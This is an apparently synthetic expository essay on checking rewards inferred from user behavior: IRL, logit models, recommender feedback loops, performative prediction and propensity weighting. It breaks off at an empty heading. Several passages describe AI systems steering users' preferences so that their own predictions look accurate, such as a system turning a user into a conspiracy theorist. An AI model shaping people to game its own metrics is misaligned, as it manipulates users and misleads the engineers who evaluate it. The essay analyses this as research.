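# Validating inferred values on behavior that the AI system has shaped

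## How values are inferred from behavior and how the inference is checked

Many AI systems contain a numerical model of what their users value. A film service uses one to fill its front page, a navigation app uses one to choose between a short route and a pleasant one, and companies that build chatbots use one to train them. Users almost never write these values down, so engineers estimate them from behavior, such as the choices users make, the ratings they give, and which of two answers they prefer. The estimate is called an *inferred reward*, because in machine learning a "reward" is the number that a system is designed to maximize.

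Engineers usually test an inferred reward by checking how well it predicts behavior that they did not use to estimate it. This method, called *behavioral validation*, suits a system that only observes people. Most of these systems also influence the people they observe, by ranking, recommending, persuading and setting defaults, and the later behavior used for the test comes from people who have used the system for months or years. A good score may then mean that the system inferred its users' values correctly, or that the users changed to match what it inferred.

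### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward and the computer searches for behavior that earns a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed choices and infers a reward under which they would make sense. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a crowded freeway. A programmer could write part of the reward by hand, such as one point for every action that brings the car's speed closer to another car's. But a good merge also keeps a safe gap in front and behind, and balancing these goals by hand takes a great deal of trial and error. Instead, a program can use existing recordings of drivers on entry ramps to estimate how a typical driver weighs safety against speed. In an early success of this method, researchers estimated an expert helicopter operator's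 preferences over 24 features of flight, then used the resulting reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced maneuvers.

Economists have done something similar for decades under other names. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey comparing the two traditions, quotes two motives from an early paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell: to model how humans and animals learn, and to obtain a reward for building an agent that can "behave successfully in a particular domain". The second motive causes trouble later, because such an agent often works among the people whose behavior was used to infer the reward.

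Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) also identified the method's basic weakness, which they called degeneracy. Many different rewards can explain the same behavior. A reward of zero for everything explains any behavior, since no action is then better than any other. To get a usable answer, the analyst has to add assumptions. The main one is a *choice model*, a rule that links a person's preferences to the probability that they choose each of the options shown.

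### The logit choice model

The classic choice model is the logit. Each option $i$ has a score $u_i$, and the probability that a person picks it from the options shown is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

where the sum runs over all the options on display. *Logic-Logit* (2026) traces the formula to work by Luce in 1959 and Plackett in 1975, and its usual justification to the economist Daniel McFadden. On McFadden's account people always take the option with the highest utility, but part of that utility is random from the analyst's point of view. If the random part follows a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the logit formula follows exactly, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) shows.

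Suppose a viewer, Maya, chooses each evening between a comedy with a score of 2 and a drama with a score of 1, and her probability of choosing each is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ about 2.72, she picks the comedy with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73 percent. An analyst who doesn't know the scores works backward from her choices. After seeing 73 comedies and 27 dramas in a hundred evenings, the analyst takes the natural logarithm of 73/27 and concludes that the comedy scores about one point higher. The analyst can recover only the gap between the scores, because 12 and 11 would fit her choices just as well as 2 and 1.

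Even the gap depends on an assumption about how carefully Maya chooses. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, use a common version of the rule that multiplies every score by a "rationality constant", β. When β is zero, choices are random, and as it grows, the person picks the best option more reliably. A gap of half a point with β at 2 produces 73 percent comedies, and so does a gap of two points with β at 0.5. A mild preference that Maya follows carefully looks the same in the data as a strong one that she follows carelessly. In simulations, Chan and colleagues found that treating a person's systematic biases as random errors could give a worse estimate than keeping the initial guess.

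With two options, the logit formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which is also the standard way to train the reward models behind chatbots. A judge compares two answers, and the training procedure, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adjusts the scores to make the judge's recorded choices as probable as possible. The same arithmetic therefore applies to Maya choosing films and to a person rating an assistant's replies. In both cases the formula covers only the options on display, so Maya's hundred evenings provide no direct information about a documentary that never appeared on her screen.

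### Why the check uses held-out behavior

An inferred reward is easy to check in a simulation because the experimenter can write down a true reward, generate behavior from it, run the inference and compare the two rewards. Arora and Doshi describe one measure for this comparison, inverse learning error, which is the value a learner loses by acting on the learned reward, as measured by the true reward. Computing it requires the true reward, which nobody has for a real person.

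Asking people what they value does not solve the problem. Chan and colleagues consider an experiment in which researchers compare subjects' reports of their own reward functions with what a program infers from their behavior. The researchers would still have to interpret the reports, and if they misjudged the biases in them, they "would remain deluded about the subjects' true preferences". *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) argues that reward learning is useful precisely when no one can write the true reward by hand, so success on benchmarks with a known reward gives little assurance about the real cases.

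Inferred values can only be checked against behavior. The analyst sets aside part of the data, estimates the reward from the rest, and tests how well it predicts the part set aside. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) did this with two weeks of real trips, split by date into 110 million routes for training and 10 million for validation. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the driven route exactly. On the worldwide driving test, the learned reward predicted 49.6 percent of routes correctly, compared with 42.8 percent for a baseline that chose the fastest route after hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

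Scores like these measure how well a system predicts behavior, which is only a proxy for value. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) argues that clicks and views over-represent fast, emotional reactions, which may differ from what people would want on reflection. That gap would exist even if the system influenced no one.

A second condition is that the test behavior must not depend on the system under test. Weather forecasting meets this condition because the forecast does not affect the rain. For ratings, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, call the condition "preference independence". A user's rating should depend only on the user's judgment of the item, and not on the prediction that the rating will later be used to check. They note that designers routinely assume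 this is true and use the same ratings to score a system's accuracy and to retrain it.

The Google Maps test shows how easily the condition can fail. Google collected the trips in active navigation mode, so the drivers were already getting directions, presumably from the older routing system. If so, any tendency to follow them would have favored the old baseline, and the new model's gain is probably understated. Once the new model gives the directions, that tendency favors the new model instead. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) describes the measure as the share of traveled routes that exactly match the route Google Maps suggests. A driver who follows the app's suggestion raises that share, whatever route she would have chosen on her own.

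### How a recommender breaks the assumption

A recommender does this continuously. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) gives a formal model of the loop. A scoring function assigns each item a relevance score for each user at each moment, the recommender shows the items with the highest scores, users choose from that list or on their own, and the system retrains on the choices. With Maya as the user, and with invented numbers, a full turn goes like this:

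1. **Predict.** Maya in fact likes comedies and dramas equally, but by chance she picked comedies on seven of her first ten evenings. The model infers a gap of 0.85 points and predicts 70 percent comedies.
2. **Show.** The front page leads with comedies. The dramas sit several rows down.
3. **Choose.** Maya usually takes something from the top of the page, and over the next hundred evenings she watches 75 comedies.
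4. **Record.** The log holds 75 comedies and 25 dramas. It holds nothing about what she would have picked from an evenly arranged page.
5. **Retrain.** The new model fits the log and widens the gap to 1.1 points.
6. **Test.** The engineers had set aside 20 of the hundred evenings at random. Maya watched comedies on 15 of them, exactly the 75 percent that the new model predicts.

The apparent success of the last step does not show whether Maya's tastes have changed. She may still like the two genres equally, in which case she would go back to watching both equally if the page went back to showing both equally. Or a hundred evenings of mostly comedy may have given her a real taste for it. The log is the same in both cases, and one can prove that logged data alone cannot distinguish them.

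The same mechanism can make people with different tastes look alike. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes a toy film recommender that learns from reactions to its own suggestions and eventually infers, wrongly, that two users have the same tastes. A version that recommends films at random does not make this error.

Pinterest, the image-sharing site, encountered the training half of the problem in practice. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) describes how the team trained its first ranking model on logs from before any such model was in use. Some months later the team trained a model with the same features on the latest logs, and it could not outperform the one already running. By then the logs covered only images that the running model had ranked highly. The team began showing randomly chosen results on a small share of requests. Models trained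 on the data from those requests outperformed those trained on the biased logs, even though the data set was much smaller.

The problem is harder to notice in testing, because nothing visibly fails. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis, 2021) points out that a new model tested on a deployed system's logs scores well for reproducing the interactions that the old system collected, rather than for meeting users' true preferences. If the old system pushed popular items, any new model that also favors popular items will look better than it is. *Recommender Systems* (2023) adds that such data therefore penalize change. A model that represents users more accurately can score worse because its best suggestions are items that those users never had the chance to choose.

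### Circular validation

Behavioral validation is *circular* when the system under test has itself influenced the evidence. The system can influence the options people see, the ratings they give afterward, or what they want. For example, a displayed prediction pulls a person's rating toward itself, an effect that Adomavicius and colleagues call preference pollution. The influence comes in degrees. A service that supplies one in twenty of the films a person watches influences the evidence less than one that supplies all of them. An inferred reward can still be correct when its validation is circular. Maya's model might have been right about her from the first week, but the test would have come out much the same if it had been wrong.

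Overfitting, a more familiar fault than circularity, occurs when a model learns the accidents of its training data, so it does well on those data and badly on anything new. Held-out data expose overfitting but cannot expose circularity, because the standard procedure splits a single log at random, and if the deployed system skewed the log, both parts carry the skew. Collecting more of the same data only makes the misleading test score more precise. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes how feedback on a system's own selections amplifies one bias when it enters the training set and reinforces another when it enters the test set.

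People also change for reasons unrelated to the system, such as having children, moving house or getting tired of comedies. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that a line of earlier work on modeling human behavior for reward inference assumed that the person's way of choosing stays fixed over time. A change that would have happened without the system, called a *natural preference shift*, is usually easy to detect because the old model's predictions become less accurate and its score drops. Fresh data then correct the model. When the system causes the change, people tend to move toward the predictions, so the score holds steady or rises and gives no one a reason to check for a change.

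Influence is not bad in itself. A good music teacher plays a pupil pieces that the pupil does not like yet, and a year later the pupil may love them. If so, the teacher's early prediction, "you will like this", came true partly because of the lessons, so it is poor evidence that the teacher had read the pupil's taste correctly. Most people would still say that the pupil gained something. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that mathematics can do little to help judge whether influence is good. In their example, an AI system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Beforehand he would want it never to show him conspiracy material, and afterward he would want it always to. Most readers side with the earlier Bob. But Carroll and colleagues found that they could make the same influence seem desirable by changing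 only the story and keeping every number the same.

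## Why accurate prediction of influenced behavior proves little

A little algebra shows how far circular validation can understate a system's error. Let $p$ be the score that Maya would give a film with no prediction in sight, and let $q$ be the prediction that the service displays. Suppose that her reported rating $r$ lands a fixed fraction $a$ of the way from her own score to the prediction:

$$r = p + a(q - p)$$

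The engineers never see $p$. They compare the prediction with the report, so the error they measure is

$$q - r = (1 - a)(q - p)$$

The true error is $q - p$, so the measured error is too small by the fraction $a$. If Maya's own score is 3 stars, the service displays 5 and $a$ is 0.35, she reports 3.7, and a prediction that is 2 stars off looks only 1.3 stars off. The distortion is larger with squared error, a common way to score models, which falls by more than half, from 4 to 1.69. The value 0.35 comes from experiments summarized by Adomavicius and colleagues, in which moving a displayed prediction by one star moved people's ratings by about that much. The other numbers are illustrative, as is the assumption that the pull grows in proportion to the gap.

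This effect matters more because it helps only the displayed prediction, and engineers mostly use test scores to choose between models. Suppose a rival model, which Maya never sees, predicts 2 stars. Its prediction is off by 1 from her own score, half the deployed model's error, but off by 1.7 from her report of 3.7, so the rival loses the comparison. If $a$ were above 0.5, the displayed prediction would beat even a rival that predicted her own score exactly.

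### Bent reports and moved preferences

In full retraining, the simplest kind, the engineers discard the old ratings and set each new prediction equal to Maya's latest report on a film of the same kind. If her reports shift toward the predictions but her own score stays at 3, each retraining cuts the error to 35 percent of what it was. The predictions run 5, 3.7, 3.25, 3.09 and settle at 3, the correct score. Averaging all her ratings so far also leads to 3, but more slowly. After three retrainings, the prediction is still 0.37 stars too high, compared with 0.09 under full retraining.

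Retraining does not have this effect if the service changes what Maya wants. Say that she would give a typical western 2 stars, that the model predicts 5, and that the service keeps recommending westerns. In each round her own score moves by a share $b$ of the remaining gap:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + b(q_t - p_t)$$

Suppose $b$ is 0.2 and Maya reports her score honestly. If nobody retrains the model, the gap shrinks by a fifth each round, from 3 stars to 2.4, then 1.92, and to about 0.32 after ten rounds. By then, Maya gives westerns 4.7 stars. The model has learned nothing, but to the engineers it would seem to have started badly and kept improving.

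Full retraining after the first round looks even better. Maya has moved to 2.6, the model now predicts 2.6, and its error stays at zero because a prediction that matches her score no longer changes it. The model is right about what Maya wants now, but it has moved her by 0.6 stars, an induced preference shift that no later rating will correct. If the model had started by predicting 1 star, she would have moved down to 1.8, and the retrained model would have had zero error there too. Retraining removes the influence of the first guess when predictions distort only the reported ratings, but part of that influence is permanent when they change the preference itself.

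The two effects can also occur together. Bent reports then keep the prediction too high for longer, so Maya's own score moves further than it otherwise would. Every row below starts from a score of 2 and a prediction of 5.

| What the system alters | Full retraining | Final prediction | Final measured error | Shift in Maya's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only ($a$ = 0.35) | every round | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
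| Preference only ($b$ = 0.2) | never | 5.00 | 0.21 to 0.32 by round ten | 2.68 |
| Preference only ($b$ = 0.2) | every round | 2.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Both | every round | 2.83 | 0 | 0.83 |

In the second row, the error is 0.32 if Maya reports honestly and 0.21 if her reports also shift toward the predictions. Without retraining, that shift changes only the measurement. The arithmetic also assumes that people move toward predictions. Someone who moves away from them would widen the gap, and the engineers would notice the rising error.

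### Why the log cannot settle the question

Suppose the service keeps only the records from after Maya settled at 2.6. Either she has always rated westerns at 2.6, or she would rate them at 2 if she had never used the service. Under the deployed policy, both cases produce the same predictions, choices and ratings with the same probabilities.

Any statistic computed from those data, including accuracy on held-out ratings and any test not yet invented, must behave the same way in both worlds. But the correct estimate of what Maya would want without the system is 2.6 in one world and 2 in the other, so no method using only those data can be right in both. Ratings from before the service launched would help somewhat, but they would not rule out a third world, in which Maya came to like westerns on her own.

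Reports pulled toward a displayed score raise the same difficulty, because each report gives one equation with two unknowns, the unaided score and the strength of the pull, $a$. A report of 3.7 after a displayed 5 fits an unaided score of 3 with $a$ at 0.35, a score of 2.4 with $a$ at 0.5, or a score of 3.7 with no pull.

In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove that data from thousands of users and films do not, in general, supply the missing equations. In their setting, an outcome depends on a person's features and on the prediction the person receives, and the deployed model computes that prediction from the same features by a fixed rule. Two people with identical features therefore always get identical predictions, and nobody observes what either would have done after a different one. A formula that ignores the prediction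 can fit the log as well as the true formula.

Their analysis also explains why ordinary testing misses the problem. They consider a model trained on data from one deployed system and tested under another. The extra error grows with the square of the influence's strength and with the average squared difference between the two systems' predictions. If the deployed system stays the same, that difference is zero, so the extra error appears only when someone replaces the system.

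Separating the two worlds requires predictions that vary for reasons unrelated to the person. If the service shows 5 stars to a random half of viewers like Maya and 4 stars to the rest, the average reports will be 3.7 and 3.35. The difference, 0.35, is $a$, and the first formula then gives an unaided score of 3. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that such randomization identifies the effect of every prediction the system had some chance of displaying, provided someone recorded the predictions.

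There are also substitutes for randomization, but they require stronger assumptions. A service might put a "recommended" badge on every film with a predicted score above 4. Films at 3.99 and 4.01 are almost alike, so a jump in ratings between them shows the effect of the badge. The estimate holds away from the cutoff only if the badge changes every film's rating by the same amount.

Randomizing what the system displays tonight shows how much the display changes people's reports, but not how much years of recommendations have already changed everyone in the experiment. Measuring that requires either a holdout group, made up of people similar to Maya who were randomly kept off the system from the start, or a long period of randomly assigned exposure.

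### Performative prediction

The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised a version of this problem in 1928, arguing that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast can still come true after publication, as long as the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) illustrates the argument with a graph of the outcome against the forecast, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast equals the outcome.

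Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into machine learning. Standard theory assumes that data come from a fixed source. They let the source depend on the deployed model, writing $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that follows from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. With $\ell(Z;\theta)$ as the model's loss, or penalty for error, on a data point $Z$, they define two kinds of success. A model is *performatively stable* if

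$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

and *performatively optimal* if

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

The formulas for stability and optimality differ only in where the data come from. A deployed model is stable if no candidate has a lower average loss on the data that the deployed model produced. A model is optimal if no candidate has a lower *performative risk*, which is a model's average loss on the data that its own deployment would produce.

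If engineers collect data while a stable model runs and search for a model that performs better on those data, by definition they will find none. That result tells them little, because a different model would have produced different data, which nobody has. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

A biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues, adapted here to films with invented numbers, shows how the two standards can differ. Left alone, some viewers would choose a comedy on 60 percent of evenings. Each percentage point by which a model's prediction exceeds 50 percent adds 0.3 points to that 60 percent. If the model predicts 60 percent, the rate without its influence, viewers choose comedies 63 percent of the time. If it is then retrained to predict 63 percent, they choose comedies 63.9 percent of the time.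 The process settles at about 64.3 percent, where the prediction matches the viewers' behavior exactly and retraining changes nothing.

That is the stable model. The optimal model, which minimizes squared error, predicts 75 percent, and its viewers choose comedies 67.5 percent of the time. Its prediction is too high, but its stronger influence makes viewers' choices less evenly split and so easier to predict, and the average squared error falls from about 0.230 to 0.225. Without the system, these viewers would choose comedies 60 percent of the time. Neither model predicts that figure, and the optimal model is further from it despite having the lower error.

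Performative optimality is therefore the wrong standard for an inferred reward, even though it corrects a weakness of stability. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into learning, which is how well a model fits current conditions, and steering, which is how much its deployment changes those conditions in its favor. The model that predicted 5 stars for Maya's westerns improved entirely by steering. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the same two ways for a recommender to improve, by predicting its users better or by making them easier to predict.

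Weak influence limits the damage to predictive accuracy. Perdomo and colleagues measure influence by how far the data distribution moves when the model's parameters change by one unit. If this sensitivity is below a threshold set by the shape of the loss function, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. Under a further condition on the loss, the upper bound on the distance between stable and optimal models shrinks as the sensitivity does. Maya's bent reports are a favorable case. A correct prediction does not change her rating, so the stable and optimal models both match the truth.

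This reassurance disappears when the model influences behavior more strongly. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a problem in which retraining converges to the worst available model, the one with the highest performative risk. In another of their examples, the average outcome always equals the prediction, whatever the model's parameter. Every model in the family is then stable, so passing the test rules out none of them. They suggest this could happen in practice when a student learns that a model predicts a poor exam result, since the student may stop studying and do poorly as a result.

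The basic framework also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before. Under that assumption, engineers can still measure unaided behavior. Miller and colleagues deploy a series of randomly varied models to estimate the strength of the influence, then deploy a model with every parameter set to zero to observe the data without it. The assumption fails for Maya's westerns. Once her score has moved to 2.6, it stays there after the predictions are switched off, and the engineers would mistake it for her original score. Researchers have since extended the theory to populations that change over time, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that retraining can still converge to a stable model in that setting, but that model may have the same defect.

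### Stricter tests of accuracy

Even a stricter test than average error can fail to expose the influence. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other figure. *Multicalibration* requires this within many subgroups as well. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a predictor can be multicalibrated on data it influences, and that an efficient procedure can find such a predictor even if people's behavior changes abruptly as predictions change. Outcomes then look as if they were drawn from the predictor's probabilities, so an observer could easily conclude that the predictor has no influence.

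Perdomo also shows that a well-calibrated predictor can still be very inaccurate. In his construction, an event is one percentage point more likely than predicted when the prediction is 50 percent or lower, and one point less likely when it is higher. A predictor that switches at random between 50 percent and slightly above 50 percent can come arbitrarily close to perfect calibration. Yet its squared error is about 0.25, the worst that any predictor can have in this setting. Always predicting 0 percent, or always predicting 100 percent, would be wrong only once in a hundred times.

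The construction is artificial, but it completely separates calibration from predictive skill. The better-scoring predictors don't help validate inferred values either. A recommender that always predicted 100 percent would nearly always be right because its prediction had led nearly everyone to comply.

### Accurate medical models that do harm

People sometimes predict an outcome so that they can change it. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a 2026 survey of this research, gives the example of predicting a medical condition in order to prevent it. When prevention succeeds, some of the model's predictions turn out wrong. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) studies the reverse case, in which a model harms patients and still looks accurate.

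Their hypothetical example concerns radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, a medical center decides to reserve the therapy for patients with the longest expected survival. It trains a model on past records, and the model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner. The center stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who benefited most no longer receive it.

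Suppose that when everyone received radiotherapy, 60 percent of patients with slow-growing tumors and 40 percent of those with fast-growing tumors survived six months. Withholding the therapy from the second group lowers its survival to 25 percent. If the groups are equally large, overall survival drops from 50 to 42.5 percent. Medical researchers often score such models by the AUC, the chance that a random survivor had a better predicted outcome than a random patient who died, with ties counting half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.68 because survival now differs more between the two groups the model distinguishes.

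van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such cases form a substantial class, in a simplified setting where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one and the new policy depends on one yes-or-no feature. They list eight combinations of the old policy, the meaning of the predicted outcome and the direction in which the AUC moved. A rising AUC goes with harm in two combinations and with benefit in two, and so does a falling one. In their simulations, harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC without any extreme treatment effects. The opposite mistake is possible as well: a hospital might withdraw a helpful model because its score had fallen.

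The change in the radiotherapy example does show up in calibration, since the model predicted 40 percent survival for a group in which 25 percent now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a model is calibrated both before and after it begins to guide treatment, then either treatment did not change or it changed only where it makes no difference. Lost calibration therefore shows that the model affected outcomes, but not whether it helped. The usual response, retraining the model on the new records, would erase this signal. The model would predict 25 percent survival for the fast-growing group, the center would go on withholding treatment, and the predictions would be calibrated again, making the harmful policy performatively stable.

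They recommend a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, then compares how their patients fare. This works because doctors can record survival without consulting the model. It is harder to record what a person would want without a recommender. A comparable trial of a recommender needs a group that it has not influenced and a measure of preference that does not depend on its predictions.

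## How ranking, defaults and selective exposure shape the recorded choices

A recommender can distort the evidence about Maya's tastes without changing them. Even if she reports her tastes honestly, the record will misrepresent them, because the system decided which films she could react to and how prominently each one appeared. Engineers have good corrections for this distortion, but these corrections assume that her tastes haven't changed.

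### Selective exposure

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* describes a toy film recommender that wrongly infers from incomplete records that two viewers have the same tastes. One likes drama and horror, and the other likes drama and science fiction. By chance, the service first recommends a drama to both. Both rate it highly, so the model recommends more drama. The service doesn't record how the first viewer feels about horror or how the second feels about science fiction. The next model trains only on drama ratings, and testing it on held-out ratings cannot reveal its mistake because those are all for dramas too.

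In statistics, ratings are *missing at random* if, given the recorded data, the chance that a rating is missing does not depend on what the rating would have been. Otherwise they are *missing not at random*. Film and song ratings are usually missing not at random, because people tend to play what they expect to like. An estimate that ignores the missing ratings is then biased, and its error on held-out ratings can be arbitrarily far from its error on the whole catalogue.

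In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) studied ratings on LaunchCast, a Yahoo radio service whose listeners could shape their own station by rating songs. In the summer of 2006, 35,786 listeners joined a study that asked each of them to rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000. For the 5,400 who had already rated at least ten songs from that set in ordinary use, the researchers compared those earlier ratings with the ratings of the random songs. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs.

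The ordinary log held few of the songs that people disliked. About 1,700 ratings of the same song by the same person appeared in both sets and agreed well, so the listeners had not simply become harsher. Listeners' own habits added to the gap. 94 percent said they "very often" rate a song they love, against 37 percent for a song that leaves them neutral.

### Position, defaults and the menu

Exposure is usually a matter of degree. A film on the second screen is available, but fewer people will find it. *Choice architecture* is the arrangement of options, including their order, which one is the default, and which alternatives are offered.

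The logit formula shows how each of these can be mistaken for a preference. Suppose Maya likes a comedy and a drama equally, and the top place on the page doubles a film's weight in the formula. With the comedy on top, she picks it two times out of three. An analyst who ignores position concludes that the comedy scores 0.69 points higher, the natural logarithm of 2.

The make-up of the menu can have an even larger effect. If a page holds nine comedies and one drama, all equally appealing to Maya, the formula predicts that she will pick a comedy on 90 percent of evenings, and an analyst who counts only genres will infer a gap of 2.2 points. An analyst who records the whole menu will correctly infer no gap, provided that Maya treats the comedies as nine separate options. If they are all much the same to her, she may pick a comedy only half the time, and the second analyst will conclude that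 she greatly prefers the drama.

Measuring the effect of position on real people is hard because services put their best options at the top. A hotel listed first may get more clicks because of its position or because it is a better hotel. Data from the travel site Expedia can separate these explanations because the site listed hotels in random order for some searches. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2022) describes 166,039 searches from late 2012 to mid-2013, about 30 percent of which were randomly ordered. An earlier analysis of the same experiment, *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018), found that the order changed which hotels people looked at, but a hotel's position made no difference to whether people booked it once they had opened its page. The average position effect was $1.92, less than earlier studies had estimated without random ordering.

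Clicks are therefore worse evidence of preference than bookings among the hotels a person has opened, though neither is evidence about hotels she never scrolled down to. An analyst also cannot correct for ranking by subtracting a fixed bonus for each place on the list. Greminger found that cheaper hotels, and hotels with more overall appeal, gained more from moving up. An algorithm that puts appealing hotels first will therefore exaggerate their lead over the rest in the log.

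The evidence on defaults is thinner. In a working paper on hotel booking sites, Eisfeld reports that most clicks and purchases occur under the default ranking, even though users can sort the list differently. Without a randomized default, we can't tell whether people like the order or never thought to change it. Inferring a reward by treating every choice under the default as a considered preference assumes that they like it.

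### What repeated retraining does in simulations

In a simulation, researchers can hold preferences fixed and see how much the recorded choices still change. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) did this in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, using 100 simulated users and six recommenders, including one that ranked items at random and an "ideal" one that ranked them by their true value to each user. The users could judge items almost perfectly for themselves, but they also favored items near the top of the list. An item in tenth place had to look more than six times as attractive as the one in first place before a user would choose it.

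In one version, the team trained each system once, halfway through a run of 100 steps. In another, it trained the systems after ten steps and retrained them at every step after that. To measure how alike users had become, the team paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. After a single training, this overlap rose slightly above its level under ideal recommendations and then fell back. With repeated retraining, it rose above the ideal level for every system except the random one and kept growing, with no matching gain in value to the users. Users who lost the most value generally overlapped most with the user they were paired with. Because the simulation had fixed users' tastes in advance, an analyst reading the log would have seen a convergence in tastes that had not happened.

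*The Diversity Paradox revisited* starts from real records of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 listeners on the music site Last.fm. It then simulates two years of choices under eight recommenders, each retrained monthly. An "adoption rate" between 0 and 1 sets the probability that a user picks from the recommended list instead of choosing independently.

On the Amazon data, purchases became concentrated on fewer products. The study measures concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every product sells equally and approaches 1 when a few account for nearly all sales. Under one recommender, it rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. The overlap between shoppers more than doubled under three of the eight recommenders. The effects were much milder on the Last.fm data, where overlap rose by 15 percent at most and fell slightly under one recommender.

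The results for variety in each person's own consumption were more confusing. By the end of the two years, Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations had spread their listening more evenly. Within each run, though, individual variety fell over the months on both data sets and at every adoption rate, including zero, so the recommender cannot be the only cause. The simulated users drew 40 percent of the options they considered from their own past choices and another 40 percent from popular items, which might be enough to narrow their consumption without any recommender.

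Feedback does not always make users look more alike. When *Breaking Feedback Loops* reran Chaney and colleagues' environment, a model that learned from its own recommendations gave users less similar suggestions than one that learned from randomly chosen items. Engineers therefore cannot rule out selective exposure just because users' choices look varied.

### Reweighting the log

The standard correction gives more weight to reactions that the log was unlikely to contain. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, compare showing someone a film to giving a patient a drug. In both cases, analysts see the outcome only for the treatments that people received, and they want to know what other treatments would have done. The chance that a particular rating enters the log is its *propensity*. *Inverse propensity weighting* divides each recorded error by its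 propensity:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{log}} \frac{\delta_i}{P_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of films in the catalogue, rated or not, $\delta_i$ is the model's error on film $i$, and $P_i$ is the propensity.

Suppose the catalogue holds 100 comedies and 100 dramas. Each of Maya's comedy ratings has an 80 percent chance of entering the log, and each of her drama ratings has a 10 percent chance, so the log will contain about 80 comedy ratings and 10 drama ratings. Model A is good on comedies and poor on dramas, while model B is mediocre on both.

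| | Error on each comedy | Error on each drama | Plain average over the log | Weighted average | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 stars | 2 stars | 0.67 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Model B | 1 star | 1 star | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The plain average makes model A look better because it gives the dramas too little weight. To correct this, each comedy is weighted by 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each drama by 1/0.1 = 10. Model A's total error is then 80 × 0.5 × 1.25 + 10 × 2 × 10 = 250 stars, or 1.25 stars per film across the 200 films. This is higher than model B's error, so the weighted average correctly ranks model B first.

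Schnabel and colleagues produced the same reversal with film ratings, using a complete table filled in by computer so they could calculate the true errors. One set of predictions had five stars for some one-star films, and another had five stars for the same number of four-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, respectively. The plain average over a realistic log gave 0.011 and 0.173, so the predictions with the larger true error appeared more accurate. The weighted average recovered both true figures.

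Weighting makes the estimate less stable. If each drama had only a 1 percent chance of entering the log, a single drama rating would count as 100, and one unusual rating could decide the comparison. If the service never shows dramas, there are no drama ratings to weight. The method therefore requires every film to have some chance of appearing, which isn't true of a system that always shows its top predictions.

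Engineers also have to know the propensities. A service that picks its recommendations partly at random can record these probabilities as it makes each pick. When users decide what to watch and rate, engineers have to estimate the probabilities, and a wrong estimate leaves some of the bias uncorrected.

### Test sets from random exposure

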